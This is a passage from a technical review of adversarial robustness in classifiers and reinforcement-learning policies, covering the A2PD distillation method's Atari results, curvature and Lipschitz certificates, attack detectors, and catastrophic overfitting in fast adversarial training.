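| A2PD student | PGD, 10 steps | 20.3 | 1,614.0 | 15,953 |
| A2PD student | PGD, 20 steps | 20.1 | 1,614.7 | 14,160 |
| Plain DQN | None | about 20.7 | about 1,308 | about 36,940 |
| SA-DQN | None | 21.0 | 1,041.4 | 15,172 |
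| SA-DQN | PGD, 10 steps | 20.1 | 1,043.6 | 15,280 |

The students were barely affected by the attacks, unlike the plain DQN agent in Zhang and colleagues' Pong tests. A2PD's teacher scored zero on Freeway under every attack. Something in the distillation made the students much harder to fool with this kind of attack.

A2PD clearly outperforms RS-DQN, but most of that advantage is absent against SA-DQN. Under four-step PGD, A2PD scored 1,607 to RS-DQN's 191 on Bank Heist, and 16,120 to 5,753 on Road Runner. Under ten-step PGD, A2PD and SA-DQN differ by less than 700 points on Road Runner, while the A2PD student's rewards have a standard deviation of 2,834. A2PD has a clear lead over SA-DQN only on Bank Heist, and that lead exists even without an attack, helped by a teacher that scored about 300 points more than the plain DQN in the other study. SA-DQN was just as stable relative to its own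 unattacked reward.

The robust students also scored lower than their teachers on some games when neither was attacked. The Road Runner student scored about 61% lower, and the Boxing student about 25% lower (71.6 against roughly 95). SA-DQN had a similar percentage drop on Road Runner. On Freeway, Pong and Bank Heist, the students matched their teachers.

The claim that A2PD saves computation is easier to accept. According to the revision, A2PD training took 27% as long as adversarial training with 20-step PGD, averaged over the five games. The timings cover 50 epochs of training, so they exclude the time spent on the teacher.

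### Which part of the loss does the work?

The natural test is to train a student without the penalty (β = 0) and attack it, but there is little evidence from such a test. An appendix to the first preprint describes a sweep over eight values of β and reports that the students were robust "as long as β ≠ 0". This suggests a comparison with a student trained without the penalty, but the discussion doesn't give that student's reward. The revision's sweep covers values from 0.001 to 100 and doesn't include zero.

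Across the values of β that Qu and colleagues tested, reward under attack generally rose with β and then fell, while reward without attack gradually declined. The rise suggests that the penalty helps. But students with β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 were all robust without losing reward. If a hundredfold change in the penalty's weight makes so little difference, the gap loss may account for most of the robustness. These results aren't enough to tell, because the penalty may still matter at a small weight if the gradient is large.

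It is not entirely clear which penalty the first experiments used. The first preprint's settings include two weights for a "Jacobian consistency" term, but its formula for the penalty has no such term. The revision's settings omit both weights.

The classifier experiments of Chen and colleagues are useful here because they used the gap loss alone. The table shows the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks under attacks with a budget of 0.04, about ten grey levels. BIM is an iterated FGSM that starts from the clean image. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed budget and searches for a small perturbation that closes a gap between logits.

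| Attack | Cross-entropy | Gap loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| PGD, 40 steps, random start | 0.0% | 5.91% |
| C&W | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The gap loss gave substantial protection from the simplest attacks and almost none from the strongest. When Chen and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 41.57%, compared with 41.50% with cross-entropy. The Atari budget of one grey level is much smaller than the budget in those experiments, so these percentages don't carry over to policies. But the results make it plausible that a student trained with β = 0 would have looked robust in A2PD's tests, and they are a reason to test with stronger attacks.

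### Attacks and states outside the tests

A2PD's version of PGD is closer to BIM than to the PGD in that table. It starts from the true state and takes K steps, each with a budget of ε/K. The perturbation can reach the edge of the full budget only if all the steps point the same way, so later steps can't make up for a bad first one. Going from 4 steps to 20 follows the curve of the loss more closely but doesn't remove this limitation. A random start and larger steps would have made the test harder.

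All the attacks in the two preprints also relied on the student's own gradients, which the penalty is designed to shrink. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, developed a black-box attack on Atari policies that needs only the policy's inputs and action probabilities. The A2PD preprints cite that paper for its finding that changing a single pixel in a few frames can sharply reduce a policy's reward, but neither tests A2PD against the attack. In later work on robust imitation, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) trained adversaries to find the perturbations that change a policy's actions most, and found these perturbations more damaging than noise chosen without regard to the policy.

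A2PD is also limited by its training data. The student learns from states that the teacher visited, and the penalty flattens the loss only there. If an attack or its own error makes the student act differently from the teacher, it may reach states that the data doesn't cover. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports this failure in a different task, steering several agents without collisions. Students distilled with a smoothness term copied their teacher almost perfectly in training but failed in use because they reached states the teacher had never visited. Computing the smoothness term on the policy's own trajectories avoided the problem. A2PD's students evidently coped on Pong and Bank Heist, but unfamiliar states may partly explain why the Road Runner student fell so far short of its teacher even without an attack.

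## When are the truncation errors of two actions equal?

A policy's choice depends only on the differences between its scores. If the same nonlinear term appears in every score, the linear approximation can have a large truncation error for each score and still give the differences exactly, because equal errors cancel.

Adding 15x₁² to all three scores of the earlier three-action policy doesn't change the scores, gradients or first-order radii at the state (0, 0), because the new term and its slope are both zero there. At the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1), the term equals 0.15, so the scores become 0.85, 0.75 and 0.75 instead of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The first action still leads by 0.1, even though each score's truncation error is larger than that lead.

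If we add 15x₁² to z₂ alone, then at the same perturbation z₂ rises to 0.75 while z₁ stays at 0.7, so the gap is −0.05 and the agent takes the second action. All these versions of the policy have the same values and slopes at (0, 0), so we can't use those to predict which version will switch actions.

In most networks, a simple formula gives the part of the error that does not cancel. The output layer computes each logit or Q-value as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, z(a) = w(a) · h + b(a). If e is the vector of those units' truncation errors, the error of z(a) is w(a) · e, and the error of the gap between actions a and b is

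(w(a) − w(b)) · e

The two truncation errors are equal if both actions put the same weights on the units, but then the gap between the actions' outputs could never change. Otherwise, the weight differences have to cancel out across the units that respond nonlinearly, which would be a coincidence for any particular perturbation. Exact equality is probably rare in a trained network, so it is more useful to ask how much of the error the two actions share.

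### Probabilities leave no room for a shared error

Qu and colleagues called equal errors "a common assumption" when they derived A2PD, but they applied it to action probabilities, where it is a strong assumption. Probabilities sum to one before and after the perturbation, and their slopes in any direction sum to zero, so their truncation errors sum to zero. If the errors are all equal, they are all zero. Assuming equal errors for every rival and every perturbation in the budget therefore means assuming that the probabilities are exactly linear throughout the budget.

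With only two actions, the errors always have opposite signs, so they add up in the probability gap instead of cancelling. The earlier agent has a logit gap of 6 that falls by 1 per unit of movement, so after 6 units the two actions tie at a probability of 0.5 each. The linear expansion predicts 0.983 for the preferred action and 0.017 for the other, so the errors are −0.483 and +0.483, and the predicted probability gap is wrong by 0.965.

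Taking logarithms removes the problem. The softmax formula gives log p(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(b)), and the last term is the same for every action. The gap between two log-probabilities therefore equals the gap between the two logits, without the curvature that the softmax adds. Two actions have equal probabilities exactly when their logits are equal, so an analyst loses nothing by expanding the logits.

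The difference between logits and probabilities is clearest in a ReLU network. Within one linear region, the logits have no truncation error, so the assumption holds trivially, but the probabilities are still nonlinear. If a perturbation crosses into another region, the logits can have errors too. When a unit in the last hidden layer switches on, it adds an error to each action's logit in proportion to that action's weight on the unit.

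### Q-values and the duelling network

Q-values don't have to sum to anything, so they can have a large error in common. One network design separates out the part that cancels. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put two branches on top of the same convolutional layers. One branch outputs a single number V, an estimate of how good the state is. The other outputs an advantage A for each action, which measures how the action compares with the alternatives. The network combines them as

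Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (mean of A over all actions)

Subtracting one Q-value from another cancels both V and the mean, leaving the difference between the two advantages. The choice of action therefore doesn't depend on V, however nonlinear the value branch is, and the agent can act without computing V. But the design doesn't prevent the two advantages from having unequal truncation errors.

An ordinary DQN has no such branches, but its Q-values can similarly be split into their mean and each action's deviation from it. The error in the mean always cancels when two actions are compared. This could matter a great deal, because Q-values are often large compared with the gaps between them. Wang and colleagues report that in the game Seaquest, the average gap between the best and second-best action was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. An error of 0.3% of that value would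 be enough to reverse the choice if it affected only one of the two actions, but would have no effect on the choice if it affected both equally.

They also plotted the Jacobians of the two branches for Enduro, a driving game. With no cars immediately ahead, the value branch responded to the road, the score and especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage branch barely responded to the image. With a car directly in front, the advantage branch responded too. These are only two moments from one game, but they fit the earlier suggestion that Q-values share trends that have little effect on which action is chosen.

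### A bound in place of the assumption

A limit on the gap's curvature makes the assumption unnecessary. Suppose that moving the input by a distance t, measured in ℓ2, changes the gap's gradient by at most Kt. In other words, the gradient is K-Lipschitz. On the way to a perturbation of length ε, the gradient then drifts from its starting value by at most Kε, and by half that on average. The truncation error of the gap can't exceed ½Kε², so the action is safe against this rival whenever

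G − ε‖g‖₂ − ½Kε² > 0

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, solve this for the largest safe budget:

r = (√(‖g‖₂² + 2KG) − ‖g‖₂) / K

As K approaches zero, r approaches the first-order radius G/‖g‖₂.

If 15x₁² is added to z₂ alone, the gap is 0.6 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 15x₁² and K is 30. The radius against action 2 falls from 0.166 to (√(13 + 36) − √13)/30 ≈ 0.113. At that distance, the gradient accounts for about two thirds of the possible fall in the gap and curvature for the rest. The true distance to the switch is 0.118, so the bound is close, but the linear estimate of 0.166 is about 40% too large. Action 2 is now a closer rival than action 3, which is still 0.154 away.

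Under this formula, a flat gradient by itself guarantees only a small radius. If training reduced g to zero without changing G or K, the guaranteed radius would be √(2G/K) = 0.2. Increasing it further would require a larger gap or less curvature.

K has to describe the gap between two scores rather than each score separately. When all three scores contain 15x₁², the gap is linear because that term cancels, so its K is zero and the radius is 0.166. Each score has a K of 30, and adding two of them gives a valid but loose limit of 60 for the gap. The guaranteed radius would then be only 0.094, because the sum does not account for the cancellation. The Frobenius-norm bound on the first-order radius was loose for the same reason when the scores shared a trend.

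A rectifier network's gradient jumps at each crease, so no finite K covers a region that contains one. Some papers overlook this. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a first-order attack to help choose input features, assumes that the input gradient is locally Lipschitz and argues that activations such as the rectifier justify this. A rectifier's output is Lipschitz, but the assumption concerns its slope, which jumps from 0 to 1. The assumption therefore holds around an input only as far as the nearest crease.

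### What a curvature certificate costs

A certificate is a radius within which a method has proved that the decision cannot change. Computing one from the formula requires an upper bound on K for the actual network. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives such a bound for networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid. It writes the matrix of second derivatives as a sum of contributions from the layers and bounds each one using the magnitudes of the weight matrices. The bound uses the difference between the two classes' final-layer weights, so errors common to both classes cancel.

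They also found a better way to use the curvature limit. Their method replaces the hard problem of finding the nearest point where the gap is zero with one whose objective is bowl-shaped as long as the curvature stays within the limit. The distance it gives never exceeds the true distance, and a simple check shows when the two are equal. In the example with the altered z₂, the method recovers the true distance of 0.118.

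The limit on curvature gets looser with every layer. The table shows results on handwritten digits for fully connected sigmoid networks with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. Training for the penalised networks included a penalty on the curvature limit. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classified correctly and for which the method proved that no ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5 could change the label.

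| Layers | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 98.37% | 54.17% | 0.485 |
| 3 | Standard | 98.37% | 0% | 0.069 |
| 4 | Standard | 98.39% | 0% | 0.0045 |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 98.08% | 83.53% | 0.847 |
| 3 | Curvature penalty | 97.71% | 88.33% | 1.078 |
| 4 | Curvature penalty | 97.41% | 89.61% | 1.053 |

The zeros arose because the curvature limit was too loose to be useful until training reduced it, not because the deeper standard networks were fragile. CROWN, which uses slopes instead of curvature, certified an average radius of 0.195 for the same four-layer network, 43 times as much as the curvature limit did. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, but these are small networks on an easy task.

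Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional and residual networks by calculating the curvature limit one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell more. Their convolutional network reached 61.15%, compared with 79.95% after standard training. Its certified accuracy was 49.53% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each input value by less than one grey level. A fully connected network lost no clean accuracy, but it had only about 62% after standard training.

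For one of their networks, the certificates proved that 47.16% of test images were both correctly classified and safe at this radius, and PGD left 48.46% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy must therefore lie within this 1.3-point range. The same curvature limit also proves that an attack will succeed when G − ε‖g‖₂ + ½Kε² is negative, but here this only showed that robust accuracy was at most 49.74%, a looser bound than the one from PGD.

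*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) takes the idea one order further by bounding how fast the second derivatives can change in smooth, fully connected networks. A certificate can then use the actual curvature at the input, and the remainder it must bound shrinks with ε³ instead of ε².

### Lipschitz guarantees

Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee avoids truncation errors because it uses the largest gradient in a region. In the example with the altered z₂, it gives a smaller radius than the curvature methods.

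| Method | ℓ2 radius against action 2 | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| First-order radius | 0.166 | No |
| Hein and Andriushchenko | 0.096 | Yes |
| Gap, gradient and K | 0.113 | Yes |
| Singla and Feizi | 0.118 | Yes |
| True distance | 0.118 | |

Which method gives the stronger guarantee depends on how tightly each can bound the quantity it needs. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that bounds based only on a Lipschitz constant also apply to ReLU networks, but that bounds using the local gradient and curvature can be tighter near the input.

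A Lipschitz constant also depends on the region it covers. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large areas and changes sharply between them, so the constant for the whole input space mostly measures the sharp transitions. Hein and Andriushchenko calculated local bounds up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

Using a global constant takes much less computation, however, because the bound needs only a single pass through the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if the whole vector of scores has a known ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm smaller than m/(√2 · L) can change the decision, where m is the gap between the top two scores. For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants is usually too large to be useful, as it was for AlexNet, so researchers build networks whose layers each have a constant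 of at most 1 and train them to produce large gaps.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifier had a gap of 10.2, which disappeared within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a much smaller gap but a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

Such networks restrict the choice of architecture. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no global Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional models. Most Lipschitz networks before *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* reached one to two billion by replacing convolutions and attention with simple shifts of the image features. It raised certified accuracy on ImageNet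 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. The usual iterative method for finding a matrix's spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. The curvature certificates above also use spectral norms found this way, so in principle they have the same weakness. Brau and colleagues describe an attack that exploited such numerical flaws in one published certifier. The certifier had certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust, although adversarial examples existed within the certified radius for an even larger share of the test images.

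### The flatness-proxy study

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) tests what happens in image classifiers when a measure of curvature includes the part that cancels. It examines a number that other researchers had used both to certify robustness and as a training penalty. The number is the product of the squared size of the last layer's weights, the squared length of that layer's input, and a factor that is small when the classifier is confident. This product is an upper bound on a measure of the loss's curvature.

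Opazo added the same vector v to every class's weights. This adds v · h to every logit, where h is the last layer's input, much as the earlier example added 15x₁² to every score. The softmax cancels this term, so the classifier computes the same probabilities as before. When the shift was large enough to multiply the proxy by 100, the probabilities and the changes in loss under perturbation moved by at most 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Such shifts can inflate the proxy without limit.

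The common part was small in the classifiers as trained. In five of them it initially inflated the proxy by 10% to 12%, and weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights, reduced this further. Q-networks may well be different, because they need a term common to all actions to represent the value of the state, while a term common to all logits doesn't help a classifier. The Seaquest figures suggest that this term can be hundreds of times larger than the gaps.

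The study's other main result concerns the linear term, which a published certificate had dropped on the grounds that the loss gradient is zero at the end of training. Only the average gradient over the training set has to be zero there, and individual images can still have large gradients that cancel out. Opazo compared the sizes of the linear and quadratic terms in five CIFAR-10 ResNets, using the same 2,048 test images for each. The table gives medians over all 10,240 pairs of network and image. The last column compares a corrected upper limit, which includes both terms, with the actual rise in the loss.

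| Perturbation, as a fraction of the length of h | Linear term ÷ quadratic term | Corrected limit ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 38 |

The values in the middle column amount to a single measurement, because the linear term grows with the size of the perturbation and the quadratic term with its square, so their ratio must fall in inverse proportion to the size. The quadratic term here is the upper limit computed from the proxy. The true second-order term may be far smaller, so these ratios probably understate how much the linear term dominates.

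Applying the ratios to perturbed images or game screens would be a mistake, because Opazo perturbed h, the output of the network's last hidden layer, rather than the pixels. The perturbation was in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The logits are exactly linear in h, so the gaps between them have no truncation error in this experiment, and all the curvature comes from the loss function. The experiment therefore doesn't test the nonlinear layers between the pixels and h, which produce the truncation errors in the gaps when the pixels are perturbed.

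## How far from a state does the linear approximation hold?

The linear approximation is already poor for an ordinary image classifier at a perturbation budget of four grey levels, but adversarial training can keep it fairly accurate at eight. There is less evidence on policies, and most of it comes from an attempt to detect attacks.

### Two detectors for Atari policies

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents two tests that use a single observation to detect whether an attacker has altered it. Both use the loss J(s) = −log π(s, a), where a is the policy's highest-probability action at s.

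The first-order test adds a small random perturbation η to s and records the change K = J(s + η) − J(s). It estimates the mean and standard deviation of K from an unattacked run of the agent, then flags any observation whose K lies more than t standard deviations from that mean, with t chosen to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

If J were linear over the range of the noise, K would equal ∇J · η. Random noise is as likely to point up the slope as down it, so K would average zero for both altered and unaltered observations, and only its spread could differ. But in the experiments the averages were clearly separated, which is why the test worked as well as it did. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen concluded that the first-order expansion of J isn't accurate in practice.

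Their second-order test therefore measures the truncation error itself:

L = J(s + η) − J(s) − ∇J · η

Here η follows the sign of the gradient instead of being random. The test needs one gradient and two evaluations of the policy. L was usually negative at ordinary states and higher at attacked ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attribute the difference to the attacker's search for an observation near the true state where the loss for some other action is as low as possible. At such a minimum the loss can't curve steeply downwards, because a small further step would then lower it more. Ordinary states have no such limit, because training adjusts the weights and not the observations.

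The table shows the share of attacked observations that each test caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. The ranges cover seven Atari games.

| Attack | First-order test | Second-order test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41–99% | 99–100% |
| DeepFool | 27–94% | 86–100% |
| C&W | 12–79% | 71–99% |
| C&W, adapted to evade the test | 10–62% | 38–85% |

For the last row, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed attacks against each test and kept only settings that reduced the attack's effect on the policy by at most 10%.

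The first-order test's success is weaker evidence against linear logit gaps than it seems, because J includes a softmax and so is curved even when the logits are linear. With two actions, the second derivative of J with respect to the logit gap is about 0.0025 when the gap is 6 and 0.25 at a tie. Attacked observations often lie near a tie, so K could be larger on average there even if the policy's logits were exactly linear.

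The second-order test provides better evidence. If the logits were linear, J could only curve upwards, and L could never be negative. The negative values of L at ordinary states must therefore come from nonlinearity in the logits.

Neither test shows the distance at which the approximation fails. The second-order test divides its step by the length of the gradient, so its steps are largest at states where the gradient is smallest. The first-order test uses random directions, which an attacker would not choose.

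### Why random networks are nearly linear

Theory is more optimistic, but only for untrained networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with random weights and steadily narrowing layers. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs x, a perturbation of ℓ2 length around ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the output, and that an attacker can find it by following the gradient in small steps. For an Atari input, 1/√d is about 0.6%.

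One step is enough in a two-layer network, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed. Their network has a single output whose sign is the decision, so the output plays the role of the gap between two actions. They scale the inputs to length √d. With high probability, three things then hold:

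- The output is no larger than about 1.
- The gradient has a length of about 1.
- The gradient changes by at most about 1/√d per unit of distance.

These statements leave out constants and logarithms. The first two imply that a step of length about 1 would bring the output to zero if the gradient stayed constant. The third implies that the gradient is nearly constant over that step. With 28,224 inputs, √d is 168, so the gradient changes by about 0.6%.

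The gradient changes so slowly because each hidden unit adds curvature only along its own weight vector. These vectors point in random directions, so each has on average 1/d of its squared length along any given direction. The units' contributions also have random signs, so they largely cancel. The curvature is around 1/d in a typical direction and about √d times larger in the worst direction, which gives the 1/√d above.

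Rectifiers bend only at creases, and a short step crosses few of them. A step of length 1 at right angles to an input of length 168 turns the input by 1/168 of a radian. The probability that a random unit's crease lies between the old and new inputs is that angle divided by π, so about 0.2% of the units switch on or off.

Later work extended the result to more kinds of network. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved it for any fixed number of layers, under mild conditions on their widths. Montanari and Wu (2022) removed those conditions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step is also enough in random convolutional networks with smooth activations.

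Their proof relies on three conditions: the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 anywhere within a distance 2a/C. The gradient's length is then at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it downhill for the full distance lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. Most of the proof shows that random networks meet the three conditions.

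These theorems don't carry over to trained policies. The cancellation depends on independent random weights, and training makes the weights depend on one another. Training also widens the gaps, so the attacker may have to go much further than a random network would require. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Their proof also assumes that the narrowest layer's width exceeds a multiple of (log w)^k, where w is the widest layer's width and k is at least 240. No real network comes close to meeting this condition, so the theorem describes networks in the limit of large width and doesn't give a usable radius. They also show that a random network with enough layers is almost constant and has no adversarial examples.

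### Measurements on trained classifiers

The difference between a network's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD again gives a rough measure of nonlinearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to four grey levels in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After 20 more epochs of training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the network was harder to fool and a single step reduced its accuracy almost as much as twenty.

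This need not contradict the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since a linear function is vulnerable only if it is steep compared with the gap. For a given gap and slope, curvature in the harmful direction brings the decision boundary closer, as the remainder bound in the previous section implies.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that the gradient tends to point in the direction where the loss curves upwards most. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The linear approximation is therefore likely to be less accurate in the attacker's direction than in a random one.

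Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a measure of the worst error:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

where ℓ is the loss and the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. This is simply the largest truncation error of the loss. No perturbation can change the loss by more than |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. Finding the maximum requires a search, for which Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD, so their values may be too low.

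On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight grey levels, γ was around 10 for networks adversarially trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for networks trained with four or more. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, an error of 10 means that the expansion's estimate of this probability is off by a factor of about 22,000, while an error of 0.1 means a factor of about 1.1. The networks with the large errors had 0% accuracy under a strong attack, and the others had about 46%.

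The softmax also complicates this measure. The earlier agent has two actions and a logit gap of 6 that falls by exactly 1 per unit of movement. Over 12 units, its loss rises from 0.002 to 6.002, but the first-order expansion of the loss predicts only 0.03. So γ is about 6 even though the gap is linear. A large γ means that the loss is hard to extrapolate, but the first-order radius may still be right.

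### Training for low curvature

Both groups turned their measurements into training penalties. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, CURE, is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient and h is a small distance. It penalises the change in the gradient between two nearby points. Comparing points a finite distance apart is necessary because the slopes of a rectifier network's logits change only at creases.

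On CIFAR-10, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to eight grey levels from 0.0% to 36.3%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2%. Adversarial training reached 43.7% under the same attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarially trained networks are robust because their curvature is low. The result is good evidence that low curvature helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because a network can also lower CURE's penalty by making its gradients smaller everywhere.

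Qin and colleagues' method, LLR, penalises γ itself, together with the predicted change |δ · ∇ℓ(x)|. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to four grey levels, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, against 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 PGD steps, and took about a fifth of the time. At 16 grey levels, both methods fell to about 6%, and LLR's clean accuracy was only 51.2%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for the task, because the attacked images visibly contained parts of other objects.

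### When training destroys linearity

Mądry and colleagues noticed that, at large budgets, FGSM-trained networks tend to fit that one attack. This can happen suddenly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with steps of eight grey levels. At first, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

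They tracked the change with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. It was 0.85 before training, which fits the theory of random networks, and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch during the collapse. The softmax can't easily explain this drop, since it mainly affects the gradient's length, which doesn't change the cosine.

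Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped training before the collapse and tested the networks with PGD at eight grey levels. Shortening the FGSM step used in training from eight grey levels to seven raised accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%. Starting FGSM from a random point, a popular remedy, gave 45.60%. They argue that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is better for shorter perturbations. The remedy stopped working at a budget of ten grey levels.

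The same failure occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, so small perturbations switched many rectifiers on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the problem to particular filters.

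### Remedies for catastrophic overfitting

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to FGSM training. A network can't reduce this penalty just by shrinking its gradients, as it can with CURE's. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32 grey levels, but it tripled the training time because it has to differentiate through the input gradient.

*Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ELLE, which avoids that extra computation. ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third point on the line between them. If the loss is linear, its value at the third point can be interpolated from its values at the other two, so ELLE penalises the squared difference between the actual and interpolated values. For a smooth function, the difference before squaring is approximately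 proportional to the second derivative along the line. A variant, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty only when the difference is unusually large and otherwise gradually reduces the penalty.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Training | 8 grey levels | 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
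| LLR | 75.0% / 42.2% | 42.8% / 16.9% |
| CURE | 77.7% / 43.6% | 52.5% / 18.3% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% / 44.7% | 44.4% / 17.5% |
| ELLE | 80.1% / 42.8% | 59.7% / 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% / 44.3% | 59.2% / 18.0% |
| 10-step PGD | 79.1% / 47.0% | 59.6% / 24.8% |

Every linearity penalty did worse here than multi-step adversarial training, and the gap was larger at 16 grey levels. But ELLE took less than half as long as the earlier penalties and preserved clean accuracy at the larger budget. LLR did better in Qin and colleagues' tests, which used larger networks and different attacks.

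The three-point error also separates robust from ordinary networks at larger scale. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* computed it for 10,000 ImageNet images at four grey levels.

 

In this 2024 paper, the linear approximation's error averaged 0.0000082 for an adversarially trained network and 0.0000186 for one trained with a gradient penalty, both about a hundred times smaller than for a normally trained network. Because the points are random, the averages could be small even if the error is large in the attacker's direction.

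*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports that, in experiments with a simple network, high local linearity seemed sufficient but not necessary to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, looked more closely at the shape of the loss after a collapse. A network trained with steps of eight grey levels did well against FGSM at six grey levels but badly at two. They call this adaptation to particular step sizes epsilon overfitting. The loss had become strongly nonlinear even along the line used in training.

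Their method, SORA, adjusts the step size to the curvature. It compares the slope of the loss at the attacked image with the slope at the starting point, both measured along the step. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the comparison costs almost nothing. If v is a running average of the ratio between the two slopes, the largest step allowed for the next batch is

0.02 / (1 − v)

up to a cap of 16 grey levels. If the slope typically halves along the step, the limit is 0.04, or about ten grey levels. If it vanishes, the limit is about five. Each input value then moves by a random fraction of the limit, so the network can't adapt to one step size.

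A related measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the same two gradients. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign's measure gave the same early signal but required extra computation.

SORA used the maximum step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, but kept changing the step on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where the adjustment mattered most. Under AutoAttack at eight grey levels, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy on PathMNIST, while two earlier single-step methods reached only 1.9%. On ImageNet-100, its lead over the better of the two was 1.4 points. The earlier methods ran with settings tuned on other data, but Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance over which the loss stays nearly linear evidently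 depends on the data as well as the training method, so a distance measured on photographs is a poor guide to the distance on game screens.

### Checking a policy directly

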